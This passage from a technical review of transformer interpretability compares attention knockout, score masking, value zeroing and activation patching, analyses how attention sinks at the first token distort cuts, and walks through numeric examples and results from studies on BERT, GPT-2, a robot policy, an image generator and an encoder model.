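*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi et al., 2023) proposed value zeroing to measure how much one token depends on another within a layer. To score how much token $i$ depends on token $j$, the method sets $j$'s value vector to zero in all heads, but only when computing $i$'s output. The layer's queries, keys and attention weights stay the same. The score is the cosine distance between $i$'s state after the whole layer and its usual state there, so it includes the effect of the missing value through the MLP and residual additions. Repeating this for every pair of tokens gives a matrix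 of scores.

The test of these scores used five sets of grammatical agreement sentences from a benchmark called BLiMP, in which a known word determines the right answer. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, "do" was hidden and the model had to choose between "do" and "does". The cue word is "pictures", since only its number determines the verb. A reliable method should therefore give "pictures" a high score at the position of the hidden verb. The data contained 4,276 examples, half of them for testing. BERT chose correctly in 96 percent of cases, and in 99 percent after further training on the task.

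Mohebbi and colleagues measured what share of the total score fell on the cue word, and how highly the cue ranked among the other words. Value zeroing gave the cue more importance across the layers than the other methods of measuring context mixing did. Raw attention weights did worse than random scores, and gradient methods picked out the cue only in the earlier layers.

Two further tests did not rely on the expected cue alone:

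- They trained classifiers to read singular or plural from the hidden verb's state. Layers where value zeroing gave the cue more importance also tended to be layers where the classifiers did better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 in the original BERT and 0.64 after further training. For raw attention, the correlations were 0.10 and 0.08.
- They replaced input words with a marker for unknown words and measured the drop in the right answer's probability. Value zeroing scores, combined across layers, had a correlation of 0.26 with these drops in the original BERT and 0.31 after further training. No other method they tested did better, but these are modest correlations.

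BERT has only 12 layers, so the first comparison has few data points. Together, the tests are still good evidence that value zeroing measures something that attention weights don't.

Mohebbi and colleagues leave the weights intact because removing a token's vector from a layer's input changes its query and key as well as its value. This changes the attention pattern, so the experimenter is no longer comparing the same pattern with and without one contribution. This is a strong objection to deleting input vectors, but it applies only partly to score masking. A mask leaves the layer's queries and keys unchanged and preserves the proportions among the remaining weights, but it changes their size, which value zeroing avoids. Mohebbi and colleagues did not compare value zeroing with score masking, so their results don't show which works better.

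### Does value zeroing block the same information?

Geva and colleagues wrote that value zeroing "effectively results in the same blocking effect" as attention knockout. The source's value vector contributes nothing to the reader in either case, but the outputs as a whole differ, because knockout gives $v$ and value zeroing gives $(1-m)v$.

Value zeroing and masking also differ in what they block. With value zeroing, the source's key still helps determine $m$, which affects the output. In the earlier row with weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, replacing the subject with a token whose exponential is four times as large raises the subject's weight from 0.15 to 0.41. Under value zeroing, the head's average then falls from $0.85v$ to $0.59v$, even though the subject's value is zero both times. Under masking, the average is $v$ for either subject.

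Value zeroing therefore leaves a narrow route open, because in each head the reader can still receive one number that depends on the source: how much attention went to the source instead of the other positions. Zeroing the weights after the softmax, as Lasri and colleagues did in BERT, leaves the same route open unless the experimenter rescales the row. How much trained models use this route is an empirical question. But if an experiment is meant to show that no information can leave a source, masking is the right choice, because under value zeroing, replacing the source token could change the answer even if the code is correct.

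Value zeroing is more useful for measuring what a source contributes while the other messages keep their normal strength. Running both interventions on the same edges helps separate the effect of removing the source's contribution from the effect of amplifying the other messages. If both lower the answer's probability by similar amounts, amplification is less likely to explain the drop. If they don't, a third run can test amplification alone by keeping the source at its original weight and multiplying all the other weights in the row by $1/(1-m)$. The head then produces $mu+v$, a change of exactly $mv$. The effects of these runs on the final answer need not add up, because later layers are nonlinear.

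### Other ways to weaken or replace a source

Several variants keep the source but replace its value or reduce its weight. The table shows these variants applied to the subject in the three-source row, with a value of $(0,0)$ for the first token. The replacement values are again invented.

| Intervention on the subject | Weights (first token, subject, rest) | Head's average | What stays unchanged |
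|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | (0.60, 0.20) | Everything |
| Masked score | 0.94, 0, 0.06 | (0, 0.24) | Proportions among the kept weights, and a sum of one |
| Zeroed weight | 0.80, 0, 0.05 | (0, 0.20) | The size of the kept messages |
| Zeroed value for this reader | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | (0, 0.20) | All weights |
| Mean value, here (1, 1) | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | (0.15, 0.35) | All weights, and the source's average contribution |
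| Donor value, here (−4, 0) | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | (−0.60, 0.20) | All weights |
| Score plus log 0.5 | 0.86, 0.08, 0.05 | (0.32, 0.22) | Proportions among the other weights, and a sum of one |
| Zeroed key and value | Depends on the level of the scores | (0, less than 0.24) | Proportions among the other weights |

**Mean and donor values.** A mean value is an average over many prompts, while a donor value comes from one other prompt or token. If $w$ is the replacement, the head's average changes by $m(w-u)$. This change is smaller than the change from zeroing whenever $w$ is closer to $u$ than the zero vector is. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zeroing a whole attention head removes both its average output and its variation between prompts, whereas substituting the mean removes only the variation. The same reasoning applies to the value at one source, but only if the average comes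 from suitable prompts.

A donor value can test for a specific difference, such as one company versus another. But it also adds its own content, which may be what changes the answer. Both replacements keep the original key, so the route through $m$ remains.

*Local Gains and Fixed-Assignment Set Losses in Shared Set Decoders* (2026) swaps attention weights instead of values. It exchanges the weights of the chosen source and a donor source after the softmax, so their sum and all the other weights stay the same. But the chosen source is still present, and the swap does almost nothing if the two weights were nearly equal. The study therefore cautions that such a swap and a full cut are not equally strong interventions.

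**Graded suppression.** Adding $\log\eta$ to a source's score, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1, multiplies its exponential by $\eta$. After renormalization, its attention mass is

$$m'=\frac{\eta m}{\eta m+1-m}.$$

At $\eta=1$ nothing changes, and as $\eta$ approaches zero the result approaches a full mask. The head's average changes by $(m-m')(v-u)$, which has the same direction as the change from masking but is smaller. The same $\eta$ reduces a large weight proportionally less than a small one. For example, an $\eta$ of 0.5 roughly halves a weight of 0.15, to 0.08, but reduces a weight of 0.80 only to 0.67.

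For the same reason, a large penalty is not always equivalent to a mask. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) typically subtracts 10 from the scores of chosen positions, which corresponds to an $\eta$ of about 0.000045. This reduces a weight of 0.15 to less than 0.00001, but a source with a weight of 0.9999 would keep about 31 percent of the attention.

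*Mask2Cause* (Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani, 2026) uses the same form in a model that predicts time series. It adds the logarithm of a gate between 0 and 1 to each score, and the model learns the gates during training to identify which series help predict which others. A small constant inside the logarithm keeps it finite, so even a gate of zero suppresses a source only approximately. The rest of the model trains along with the gates, so it can adapt to them, unlike a finished model under attention knockout.

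**Zeroed keys and values.** A source with a zeroed key still draws attention, because its score is zero and the exponential of zero is one. *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens* (2026) makes the general point that adding a zero vector to standard attention is not equivalent to masking it. The zeroed source's weight depends on the level of the other scores, whereas the original softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If the exponentials in the example row are 16, 3 and 1, the original weights are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Zeroing the subject's key changes its exponential from 3 to 1, so it draws about 6 percent of the attention. If all three original scores were lower by 3, the original weights would be the same, but the zeroed subject would draw 54 percent, and the message from the rest of the prompt would shrink to about half its usual size.

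Zeroing a key can thus increase the attention to a source the experimenter meant to remove. The KV knockout in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* zeroes the keys and values of nine trigger tokens. Each token then adds $e^0 = 1$ to the softmax denominator, so every other message in the row is weaker than it would be under a mask. Unlike value zeroing, this method stops the original keys from affecting $m$.

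## Blocking the first token

Renormalization has its largest effect when a cut removes a source that receives most of a row's attention. In decoder-only language models, this source is usually the first token. Including the first token in a cut can therefore change the result considerably, even if that token is barely relevant to the question under study.

### Why so much attention goes to the first token

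At many positions, a head has nothing useful to add, but the softmax still makes its attention weights sum to one. If most of that weight goes to a position with a small value vector, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. This is a widely discussed explanation of attention sinks, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies.

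Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, derive a bound that makes this precise. Let $p$ be the weight on a token whose value vector has length at most $c_0$, and suppose that every other value vector has a component of at least $c_1$ in some common direction. In that direction, the head's average is at least $(1-p)c_1 - pc_0$. If the average is to be no longer than $\delta$, with $\delta$ smaller than $c_1$, then

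$$p \ge \frac{c_1-\delta}{c_0+c_1}.$$

With $c_0=0.1$, $c_1=1$ and $\delta=0.2$, the short token must receive at least 73 percent of the attention. This bound depends on the common direction, because without it the other value vectors could cancel out and the head could produce a small output without a sink.

The first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it. The first token can attend only to itself, so its hidden states don't depend on the rest of the text. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token in LLaMA3-8B has much shorter keys and values than the other tokens on average. Its attention scores are still high because its key points in a similar direction to the other tokens' queries. They also found attention sinks in small models, and even on random token sequences.

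In GPT-2 small, the attention sink at the first position seems to depend far more on the position than on the token there. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that in layers 4 to 11, the second half of 40-token inputs gave the first position an average of 56.3 percent of its attention. Setting the first token's embedding to zero only reduced this to 56.1 percent, but replacing the first position's encoding with the second's reduced it to 1.7 percent. The sink depends partly on a learned bias in the queries. Many other architectures have sinks without this bias, so sinks can arise in different ways.

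Su and colleagues cite a finding that the first token often receives more attention than any other in 98 percent of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the combined share of the last position's attention that goes to the first token and to the last position itself. Averaged over all layers and heads, this share ranged from 63.9 percent in OLMo-2 to 79.5 percent in Llama-3.1.

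### A cut that includes the sink

The row in the earlier example has weights of 0.80 on the first token, 0.15 on the subject and 0.05 on the rest of the prompt. The value vectors are still $(0,0)$, $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$.

| Sources cut | Weights (first token, subject, rest) | Head's average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | (0.60, 0.20) |
| Subject | 0.94, 0, 0.06 | (0, 0.24) |
| First token | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | (3.00, 1.00) |
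| First token and subject | 0, 0, 1 | (0, 4.00) |

Cutting the first token multiplies the other two weights by 5. The first token contributed nothing to the average, so the output keeps its direction and becomes 5 times as long. Cutting the first token together with the subject multiplies the remaining weight by 20, and the output then consists entirely of the message from the rest of the prompt, which was a minor part of the original output.

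An experimenter can easily make this second cut by accident. In "Beats Music is owned by", the first token is part of the subject, so cutting the subject also cuts the sink. Llama models usually receive a special marker before the text, and this marker becomes the sink. Cutting the subject then leaves the sink in place, but cutting "all non-subject tokens" removes it if the experimenter counts the marker as one of them. Two studies can therefore describe their cuts in the same words but amplify the remaining sources by very different amounts.

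The average attention on the first token understates this problem. If every head gave the first token 0.563 of its attention, blocking it would multiply the other weights by about 2.3. If half the heads gave it 0.20 and the other half 0.926, the average would be the same, but blocking it would multiply the other weights by 1.25 in the first half and 13.5 in the second.

### The first-position control

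Blocking attention to the first position does damage regardless of which token is there, so Geva and colleagues repeated their main experiment without ever blocking attention to that position.

| Cut from the last position | First position also cut where it belongs to the set | First position always open |
|---|---|---|
| Subject tokens, largest loss | up to 60% | up to 40% |
| Non-subject tokens, GPT-J, layers 5 to 20 | about 20% | under 5% |

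In both models, the effects of blocking the non-subject tokens and the subject still peaked at different layers. The control therefore supports the claimed order in which information reaches the last position, but it weakens claims about the size of the effects. In GPT-J, most of the loss from blocking the non-subject tokens in the middle layers depended on including the first position, so that part of the curve is not evidence that the model was still collecting information about the relation.

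Each of these averages also includes prompts that the control doesn't affect. The control changes the subject cut only when the subject comes first, and the non-subject cut only when the subject comes later, because those are the cases where the cut includes the first position. Each change in the averages must therefore come from only some of the prompts, and it is larger on those prompts than the averages suggest.

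Amplification would explain these results, but Geva and colleagues report only a bias towards the first position and don't test its cause. The model might also depend on the first token's value vector, even if that vector is small. In prompts that begin with the subject, the first token may contribute information about the subject as well. If the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, the control has no subject edges left to cut, so the loss trivially falls to zero.

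The test of single subject tokens helps rule out losing the sink as the main reason why subject cuts do damage. Keeping only the first subject token open did far more harm than keeping only the last one open. When a prompt begins with a subject of several tokens, the first subject token is also the sink, so keeping it open should have done less harm if losing the sink were the main problem.

The first position seems to matter to the prediction, but it does not seem able to supply the answer. When the last position could attend only to the first, the extraction rate fell to zero.

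### A robot policy in which masking changes the action less

If the first token serves only to absorb spare attention, setting its value to zero should have little effect, while masking it should have more because masking increases the attention weights on the other tokens. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* tests both interventions in a version of the robot model π0.5. The part of the model that produces actions has 18 layers and refines 50 action tokens together over ten denoising steps. These tokens can attend to each other and to a prefix, which consists of a beginning-of-sequence marker followed by image and language tokens.

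The marker looks like a typical sink. In layer 1, it receives 78 percent of the attention, compared with 1.2 percent for all image tokens and 11.2 percent for all language tokens. Its value vector has a length of 0.73, compared with medians of 12.50 for image tokens and 6.19 for language tokens.

The researchers intervened on the marker in 15 starting states and measured how far the final sequence of actions moved from the original.

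| Intervention on the marker | Median change in the actions | Successful episodes out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 107 |
| Score masked | 0.036 | 116 |
| Value set to zero | 0.238 | 140 |
| Value copied from another observation | 0.003 | 107 |

Setting the marker's value vector to zero changed the actions more than six times as much as masking did. A short value vector can still matter if its attention weight is large. In layer 1, the marker's share of attention multiplied by the length of its value vector is about 0.57, compared with about 0.69 for the language tokens and 0.15 for the image tokens. These are rough products of averages, but they suggest that the marker's contribution is substantial.

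Copying the marker's value vector from another observation changed almost nothing, so the vector appears to act as a nearly constant bias. The model depends on this vector, although it contains little information about the current scene. Attention that seems to do nothing may still supply a constant that later layers depend on.

Within the attention layers, however, masking caused the larger disturbance. The reported averages probably understate the difference because they leave out about half of the reading positions in layer 1. At those positions, a head puts nearly all its attention on the marker, so masking would amplify the other weights most.

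So there is no simple rule about which intervention is gentler. The study doesn't establish how the larger disturbance in the attention layers became the smaller one in the final action. Perhaps zeroing the value shifts many positions in a similar direction, so the shifts add up over layers and denoising steps, while masking causes more varied changes that partly cancel out. Testing this would require tracking both disturbances through the network.

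A large change in the output doesn't necessarily reduce success. Zeroing the value changed the actions most, yet it raised the success rate by 13.2 percentage points. In a second run, zeroing raised it by 6.0 points, and halving the value raised it by almost as much. Masking raised it by 3.6 points, which could be chance. The reason for the improvement is unclear, and the researchers report it only for this checkpoint.

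We can't infer from this result which intervention would disrupt GPT-2 less, because the robot model's action tokens attend in both directions and it produces continuous movements over several denoising steps. Geva and colleagues' first-position result would need the same comparison in their own models, with the first token's edge masked in one run and its value set to zero for the last position in another.

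### Sinks in an image generator

Sinks are not always at the start of the input. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) studied Stable Diffusion 3, which generates an image by removing noise in steps and has text and image tokens attend to each other in the same layers. The token that received the most attention in each head at each step was almost always a text token, and it was at the first index in less than 0.2 percent of cases. In layer 12, this token received an average of 9.5 percent of the attention.

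They masked the top token in every head of layer 12 and generated images for 553 prompts. The score for how well the images matched the prompts changed by −0.0005 (95 percent confidence interval: −0.0017 to 0.0007). Two learned measures of human preference showed no clear decline either. Masking the top token in layers 6, 12 and 18 together also left the match between image and prompt about the same.

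The images did change. In a separate test with 64 prompts, Wu and Summa masked the same top token in all heads of layer 12. The perceptual distance from the original image was 0.347, compared with 0.053 when they masked a random token. They conclude that sinks carry structured information about how the image develops, even though the model can match the prompt without them.

The random control matches the number of tokens masked but not the amount of attention removed. The input has more than 4,000 tokens, so a random one receives about 0.02 percent of the attention on average. Masking a token that receives 9.5 percent should change the image more, whatever information the token carries. A better control would mask enough other tokens to remove the same amount of attention.

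Amplification is a less likely explanation here than in language models, because removing 9.5 percent of the attention increases the remaining weights by only about 10 percent on average. The weights in individual rows could still change much more.

Wu and Summa also varied the strength of the mask and replaced the sink's value with zeros or a mean. None of these changes clearly affected how well the image matched the prompt. However, the reduction in attention they report for these tests matches the one from their check on the token at the first index, which is rarely the real sink in this model. The tests are therefore only weak evidence on whether masking and value replacement give similar results for real sinks.

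Masking 10 or 50 tokens lowered one of the preference scores significantly more than random masking did, but the match to the prompt remained stable, so whether a cut seems harmful can depend on the measure.

### Keeping the sink open

The most direct remedy is to leave the edge to the first token open, as Geva and colleagues did. In the three-source row, cutting only the subject multiplies the other weights by 1.18 instead of 20. However, the cut is incomplete when the first token is part of the subject or relation.

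Adding a neutral token before the prompt could avoid this problem. Ran-Milo and colleagues' results suggest that in GPT-2 the sink would move to the new token, because its location depends on position. The experimenter could then cut the whole subject without cutting the sink. Gu and colleagues note that models trained without a beginning-of-sequence token can use the end-of-sequence token instead. The baseline must also include the extra token, and the model may answer a different set of prompts correctly.

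It also helps to check where the sink is. Su and colleagues list punctuation and special markers as common sinks in BERT, and low-information patches in vision models. They describe one criterion that identifies sinks as tokens whose total incoming attention exceeds the average by a large factor, such as 1,000. This cannot work for short prompts. Every row of attention weights sums to one, so the average total per token is one, and no token in a ten-token prompt can receive more than ten. For short prompts, the share of attention a token receives in each row is more useful.

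Zhou and colleagues use a stricter cut, which they call "Attention Sink" after the phenomenon. It lets the last position attend only to the first token and itself, which is equivalent to an attention knockout of every other source. The freed weight goes to the two remaining tokens in proportion to their original weights. If the first token has a weight of 0.70, the last position 0.10 and everything else 0.20, the cut stops the head from bringing in information from the rest of the prompt but raises the two remaining weights by only a quarter, to 0.875 and 0.125.

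One experiment applied the knockout to prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", which models often complete with an amphibian. In Llama-3.1-8B, applying it in a window of layers around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy, so attention there seems to help the model process "not". Applying it around layer 17 increased accuracy. Applying it in every layer from a chosen point to the end raised accuracy from 50.5 to 67.8 percent in Llama-3.1 and from 45.2 to 65.9 percent in Mistral.

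General damage is unlikely to produce such improvements, so late attention probably favours the wrong answer in many of these prompts. The size of the gain is less certain, because Zhou and colleagues report the best result over all starting layers. In the window experiments, they also kept the attention weights in all other layers fixed, so later heads could not respond to the cut by attending elsewhere. The method removes almost every source at once, so it cannot show which word the last position needed.

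Another option is to cut only the chosen source and move all its weight to the first token, leaving the other weights unchanged. In the three-source row, cutting the subject this way gives weights of 0.95, 0 and 0.05.

Moving the attention weight from the subject to the first token has the same effect as replacing the subject's value with the first token's, so it doesn't amplify the rest of the prompt. As with any value replacement, information can still flow through the subject's key.

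Each of these cuts has a different side effect, so reporting several gives a better basis for a conclusion. If cutting the subject lowers the answer's probability with the sink closed, with the sink open and with the weight redirected, amplification is a poor explanation for the drop. If the drop appears only when the cut includes the first token, the experimenter should also cut the first token alone in the same layers. A similar drop would suggest that the subject had little to do with the original result.

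### Models with a null option or a gate

Some attention mechanisms let a head contribute little without a sink. Luo and colleagues use a softmax with a null option, which adds one to the denominator:

$$\tilde a_{ti}=\frac{e^{s_{ti}}}{1+\sum_j e^{s_{tj}}},\qquad \tilde a_{t\varnothing}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{s_{tj}}}.$$

The null option $\varnothing$ behaves like an extra source with a score of zero and a value vector of zero. If it holds 0.80 of the attention, the subject 0.15 and the rest 0.05, cutting the subject gives the same result as it did with a zero-valued first token. But a mask over the tokens cannot remove the null option, so no cut can multiply the remaining weights by more than $1/\tilde a_{t\varnothing}$, where $\tilde a_{t\varnothing}$ is the null option's original weight. With a weight of 0.80, this limit is 1.25. Cutting every token gives an output of zero, whereas an ordinary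 softmax would divide by zero.

This protection is weak in a row where the null option has little weight. With a null weight of 0.05, blocking the first token can still multiply the remaining weights by up to 20. The first token may also still act partly as a sink, especially in a model that gained the null option late in training, so it is still necessary to measure the weights.

Luo and colleagues' full method would add another side effect. It is designed for models that set how much each later layer draws from each earlier one, and it reduces the contribution of layers with an above-average null weight. Cutting a token raises the null weight along with the other remaining weights, so later layers could draw less on the whole layer where the cut was made, including information from sources the experimenter left open.

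In sigmoid attention without normalization, each weight depends only on its own score, so masking one source leaves the other weights in that layer unchanged instead of amplifying them. Gu and colleagues found that sinks did not emerge in models of up to one billion parameters trained with this kind of attention.

A gate instead multiplies the attention output by a factor that can depend on the input, so a head can contribute little even if its attention weights sum to one. Su and colleagues describe such gates as a way to reduce sinks. With less attention on the first token, blocking it would amplify the other tokens less. But the softmax still renormalizes the remaining weights, and the gate scales the resulting average. If the gate depends only on the reading position's state at the start of the layer, blocking attention in that layer cannot change the gate's value there.

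Not every gate prevents sinks. The π0.5 model has a gate in each layer, yet its beginning-of-sequence marker still receives most of the attention in layer 1. That gate depends on the denoising step, so it cannot switch off a head for one token while leaving it on for another. These predictions about cuts follow from the formulas, but measuring how much the differences affect the final output would still require knockout experiments on trained models.

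## Cutting edges compared with activation patching

Geva and colleagues compare attention knockout with causal tracing, the variant of activation patching that restores clean states after noise has corrupted the subject. They explain that causal tracing tests where critical information is, while knockout tests where it travels.

Information flow also matters in patching, because a copied state can change the answer only if later computation uses it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) describes the effect of copying a whole state as the indirect effect of the input through that site, which combines all routes from there to the output. Copying the states at every position of one layer has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input, but copying the state at one position may not, because the model can still use the states at the others. In one example, two film reviews differ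 in two words, and copying the layer 2 state at either word moves the answer about half as far as copying the whole layer.

### One state, two readers

Information can take different routes and produce the same combined effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in "Beats Music is owned by", the state at "Music" contains a feature that raises the score of "Apple" by 4. Both "owned" and "by" attend to "Music" in layers 6 and 10. In model A, only the information that "by" gets directly from "Music" affects the answer, with layer 6 contributing 3 points and layer 10 contributing 1. In model B, "owned" gets the same two contributions from "Music", and "by" gets them from "owned" in layer 12, while the information that "by" gets directly from "Music" has no effect.

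The experimenter can replace the state at "Music" with one from a prompt that lacks the feature, or cut an edge. For simplicity, we assume that the contributions add up and that renormalization has no effect of its own.

| Intervention | Change in score, model A | Change in score, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the state at "Music" after layer 5 | −4 | −4 |
| Replace the state at "Music" after layer 8 | −1 | −1 |
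| Replace the state at "Music" after layer 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut "by" off from "Music" in layer 6 | −3 | 0 |
| Cut "by" off from "Music" in layer 10 | −1 | 0 |
| Cut "owned" off from "Music" in layer 6 | 0 | −3 |
| Cut "owned" off from "Music" in layer 10 | 0 | −1 |

Replacing the state at "Music" gives the same results in both models. Let $c_{r,k}$ be what reader $r$ contributes to the answer's score by attending to the source in layer $k$. Replacing the source's state after layer $\ell$ removes everything that any position would have read from it later:

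$$G(\ell)=\sum_{r}\sum_{k>\ell}c_{r,k}.$$

Cutting one edge in one layer removes a single term of this sum. Patching each layer in turn shows the depth, because the effect shrinks by 3 at layer 6 and by 1 at layer 10. But it doesn't identify the reader, because each value is a sum over all readers.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* uses such a sweep to find the layer by which information from the first piece of a split word has reached the second. The researchers paired words that share a second piece, where the model had combined the pieces well in one word and badly in the other. They copied the state of the first piece from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. The second piece was the only later position, so the information could only go there, and copying stops helping once it has arrived. This happened by layer 1 or 2 in models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention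 direct access to relative positions. In models that learn a vector for each absolute position, the first piece remained essential through layers 5 to 8.

The experimenter could also patch the positions that might read the feature. Replacing the state at "owned" after layer 10 would lower the score by 4 in model B and leave it unchanged in model A, so a full map of patches would distinguish the two models. But "owned" could have received the feature from "Beats" rather than "Music", so the experimenter would still have to infer the connection from separate results, whereas cutting the connection tests it directly.

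### What each method can show

Knockout identifies the reader and the layers, and it needs only one prompt and two forward passes, one with the cut and one without. Patching takes two prompts and three passes, as *PatchLens* notes, and the tokens of the two prompts have to line up, which is not always possible. When *Deneb-Vritra* exchanged the names of answer options, it could patch only the 86 percent of names that had as many tokens as their replacements, while its cuts did not have this restriction.

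A cut removes everything on the edge, so it doesn't show which part of the content mattered. It also can't show that the information on the edge is enough to produce the answer. Patching is better suited to both questions. *PatchLens* treats a successful patch as evidence of sufficiency, because the state copied from the first prompt makes the model give that prompt's answer when it runs on the second.

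*How VLMs Plan What's Next* shows how much a patch can reveal about what a state contains. Each image is a strip of panels containing a shape and a letter, and a typical question is "What is the letter inside the star?" The researchers paired runs so that each kind of information the state might hold would lead to a different letter. They then copied the state at the colon where Qwen3-VL-8B produces its answer.

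Copying the colon's state from the first run into the second changed almost nothing up to layer 20. In layers 23 to 29, it made the model output the letter that the second image showed in the first run's panel, in up to 78.6 percent of cases, so the state must have represented a location there. From layer 30 on, the model repeated the first run's letter in at least 95 percent of cases. Cutting edges could have shown that the model needed the image, but not that the colon's state represents a location first and a letter later.

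Experimenters can also copy only part of a state to isolate its content further, but Tanyel and Ayvaz caution against taking a larger effect as stronger evidence. On one sentiment task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying a single learned direction of the final state moved the answer three times as far as copying the entire state. The effects of a state's orthogonal parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so when one part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must move the answer back. Training a direction to maximize its effect favors directions that the rest of the state counteracts, whether or not they isolate the concept.

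### Replacing what one edge carries

The two methods can be combined by leaving an edge open and replacing what it carries with material from another prompt. Suppose an edge has attention weight $a$ and value vector $v$ in the first prompt, and $a'$ and $v'$ in the second. Replacing its whole contribution changes the head's average by

$$a'v'-av = a(v'-v)+(a'-a)v+(a'-a)(v'-v).$$

The first term is the effect of the new value at the old weight, and the second is the effect of the new weight on the old value. The third is nonzero only if both change. If the second prompt only doubles the weight, replacing the value does nothing, while replacing the weight doubles the message. A cut can't separate the effects of the weight and the value because it removes the whole old message.

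Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, used this kind of replacement on pairs such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" They swapped only the part of the attention output from one group of tokens to a chosen receiving position and left the rest unchanged, so no other contribution was amplified. They measured how far the model's preference between the two answers moved toward its preference on the other prompt.

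In Gemma 3 12B, the direct route from the negation to the last token had an effect of only 1.3 percent. The negation acted mainly on the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", in layers 8 to 11. These and other words then affected the last token in layers 22 to 25. The researchers traced this relay without cutting any edges.

Yoon and colleagues also replaced attention weights and values separately for words such as "Spain". Most of the effect came from the weights, so negation mainly changes how strongly the model attends to "Spain" rather than the information it takes from that position. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* reports the opposite for split words in Llama 2 7B. Replacing the values at the first piece produced almost the whole effect, while replacing queries, keys or attention patterns did very little. Cutting the edges could have lowered performance in both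 studies without showing whether the weights or the values mattered more.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) divides each attention link between two positions into three, one each for the source's value, the source's key and the reader's query. Replacing the value for one reader changes only the message from the source to that reader. Replacing the key changes the source's attention weight, and the softmax then rescales the other weights. Replacing the query can change every weight in the reader's row, so it tests the reader more than any particular edge.

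*How VLMs Plan What's Next* applies all three to the heads that find the right panel. These heads operate at the word for the shape, such as "star".

| Replaced at the shape word | Result | Cases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Queries of 8 heads | The model looks for the other run's shape in its own image | 81.0 |
| Image keys of 8 heads | The model looks for its own shape in the other image's layout | 83.1 |
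| Queries and image keys of 10 heads | The model goes to the other run's panel | 95.0 |
| Image values of 16 heads | The answer stays the same | 95.4 |

The keys and queries determine which panel the head selects. The values at this stage contribute only the selected panel's location, and the locations are the same in both images.

At the colon, a second set of 32 heads reads the letter from the image. Replacing the image values for these heads made the model give the other image's letter in 93.7 percent of cases, but blocking their attention to the image left the original answer intact in 88.2 percent. The tokens between the shape word and the colon had also read the letter, so the colon could still get it from them when the edges were cut. When the values were replaced instead, the wrong letter from the 32 heads outweighed the right one from these tokens. Blocking both routes left only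 2.6 percent of answers intact. The information on these edges is enough to determine the answer, but the model can usually give the same answer without it, so cutting the edges alone would have suggested that these heads hardly matter.

Path patching uses a similar idea to test a connection between two heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study of GPT-2 small that helped inspire attention knockout, replaces one head's output with its output on another prompt. It holds all other heads at their original outputs and records the resulting query, key or value at a later head. A final run on the original prompt inserts only this recorded vector. Holding the other heads fixed excludes indirect routes through them, which an ordinary patch would include.

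### Both methods on one encoder

*Deneb-Vritra*, from November 2026, applies both knockout and patching to Laya, an encoder with 28 layers and 421 million parameters that scores each answer option at its marker token. The options' descriptions state the rules for choosing, but Laya often chooses based on the options' names instead.

To measure this name shortcut, the researchers moved every name onto the next option's description. In a question about departments, for example, the description of technical support would follow the name "billing". The model takes the shortcut if it chooses the option that now has the right name over the one with the right description. The released version did this on 52.7 percent of 951 questions, and a version the researchers fine-tuned did it on 58.8 percent.

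They then cut edges in the fine-tuned version on a sample of 320 questions. The study numbers layers from zero.

| Attention blocked | Shortcut rate (%) | Accuracy with original names (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9 | 90.3 |
| Markers to their own names, layers 14 to 17 | 16.2 | 90.0 |
| Markers to their own names, all layers | 3.8 | 90.6 |
| Markers to their own descriptions, layers 14 to 17 | 86.2 | 88.4 |
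| Names to their descriptions, all layers | 71.9 | 87.8 |
| Descriptions to their names, all layers | 71.6 | 89.1 |

Most of the shortcut depends on the markers attending directly to their own names in a few middle layers. Cutting these edges doesn't reduce accuracy with the original names, because the descriptions point to the same option as the names. Blocking descriptions from attending to names in every layer didn't reduce the shortcut, so it doesn't seem to depend on the name reaching the marker through the description tokens.

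One result is harder to interpret. Blocking the markers from attending to the text they have to classify, in all 28 layers, left accuracy with the original names at 90.3 percent. Perhaps the relevant information moves from the text to the names and descriptions, and from there to the markers. However, the cut didn't cover the two attention layers that follow the encoder. The model loses only 0.9 percentage points without these layers, but the researchers don't report a run that combines their removal with the cut, so the markers may have obtained information from the text in those layers.

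For the patching experiment, they copied states from the run with the original names into the run with swapped names. With $m$ for the correct option's lead over its strongest competitor, they measured

$$\text{restoration}=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{swapped}}}{m_{\text{original}}-m_{\text{swapped}}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the patch fully restored the original lead. These are the results for the questions about departments and topics:

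| States copied after layer | 12 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Names | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

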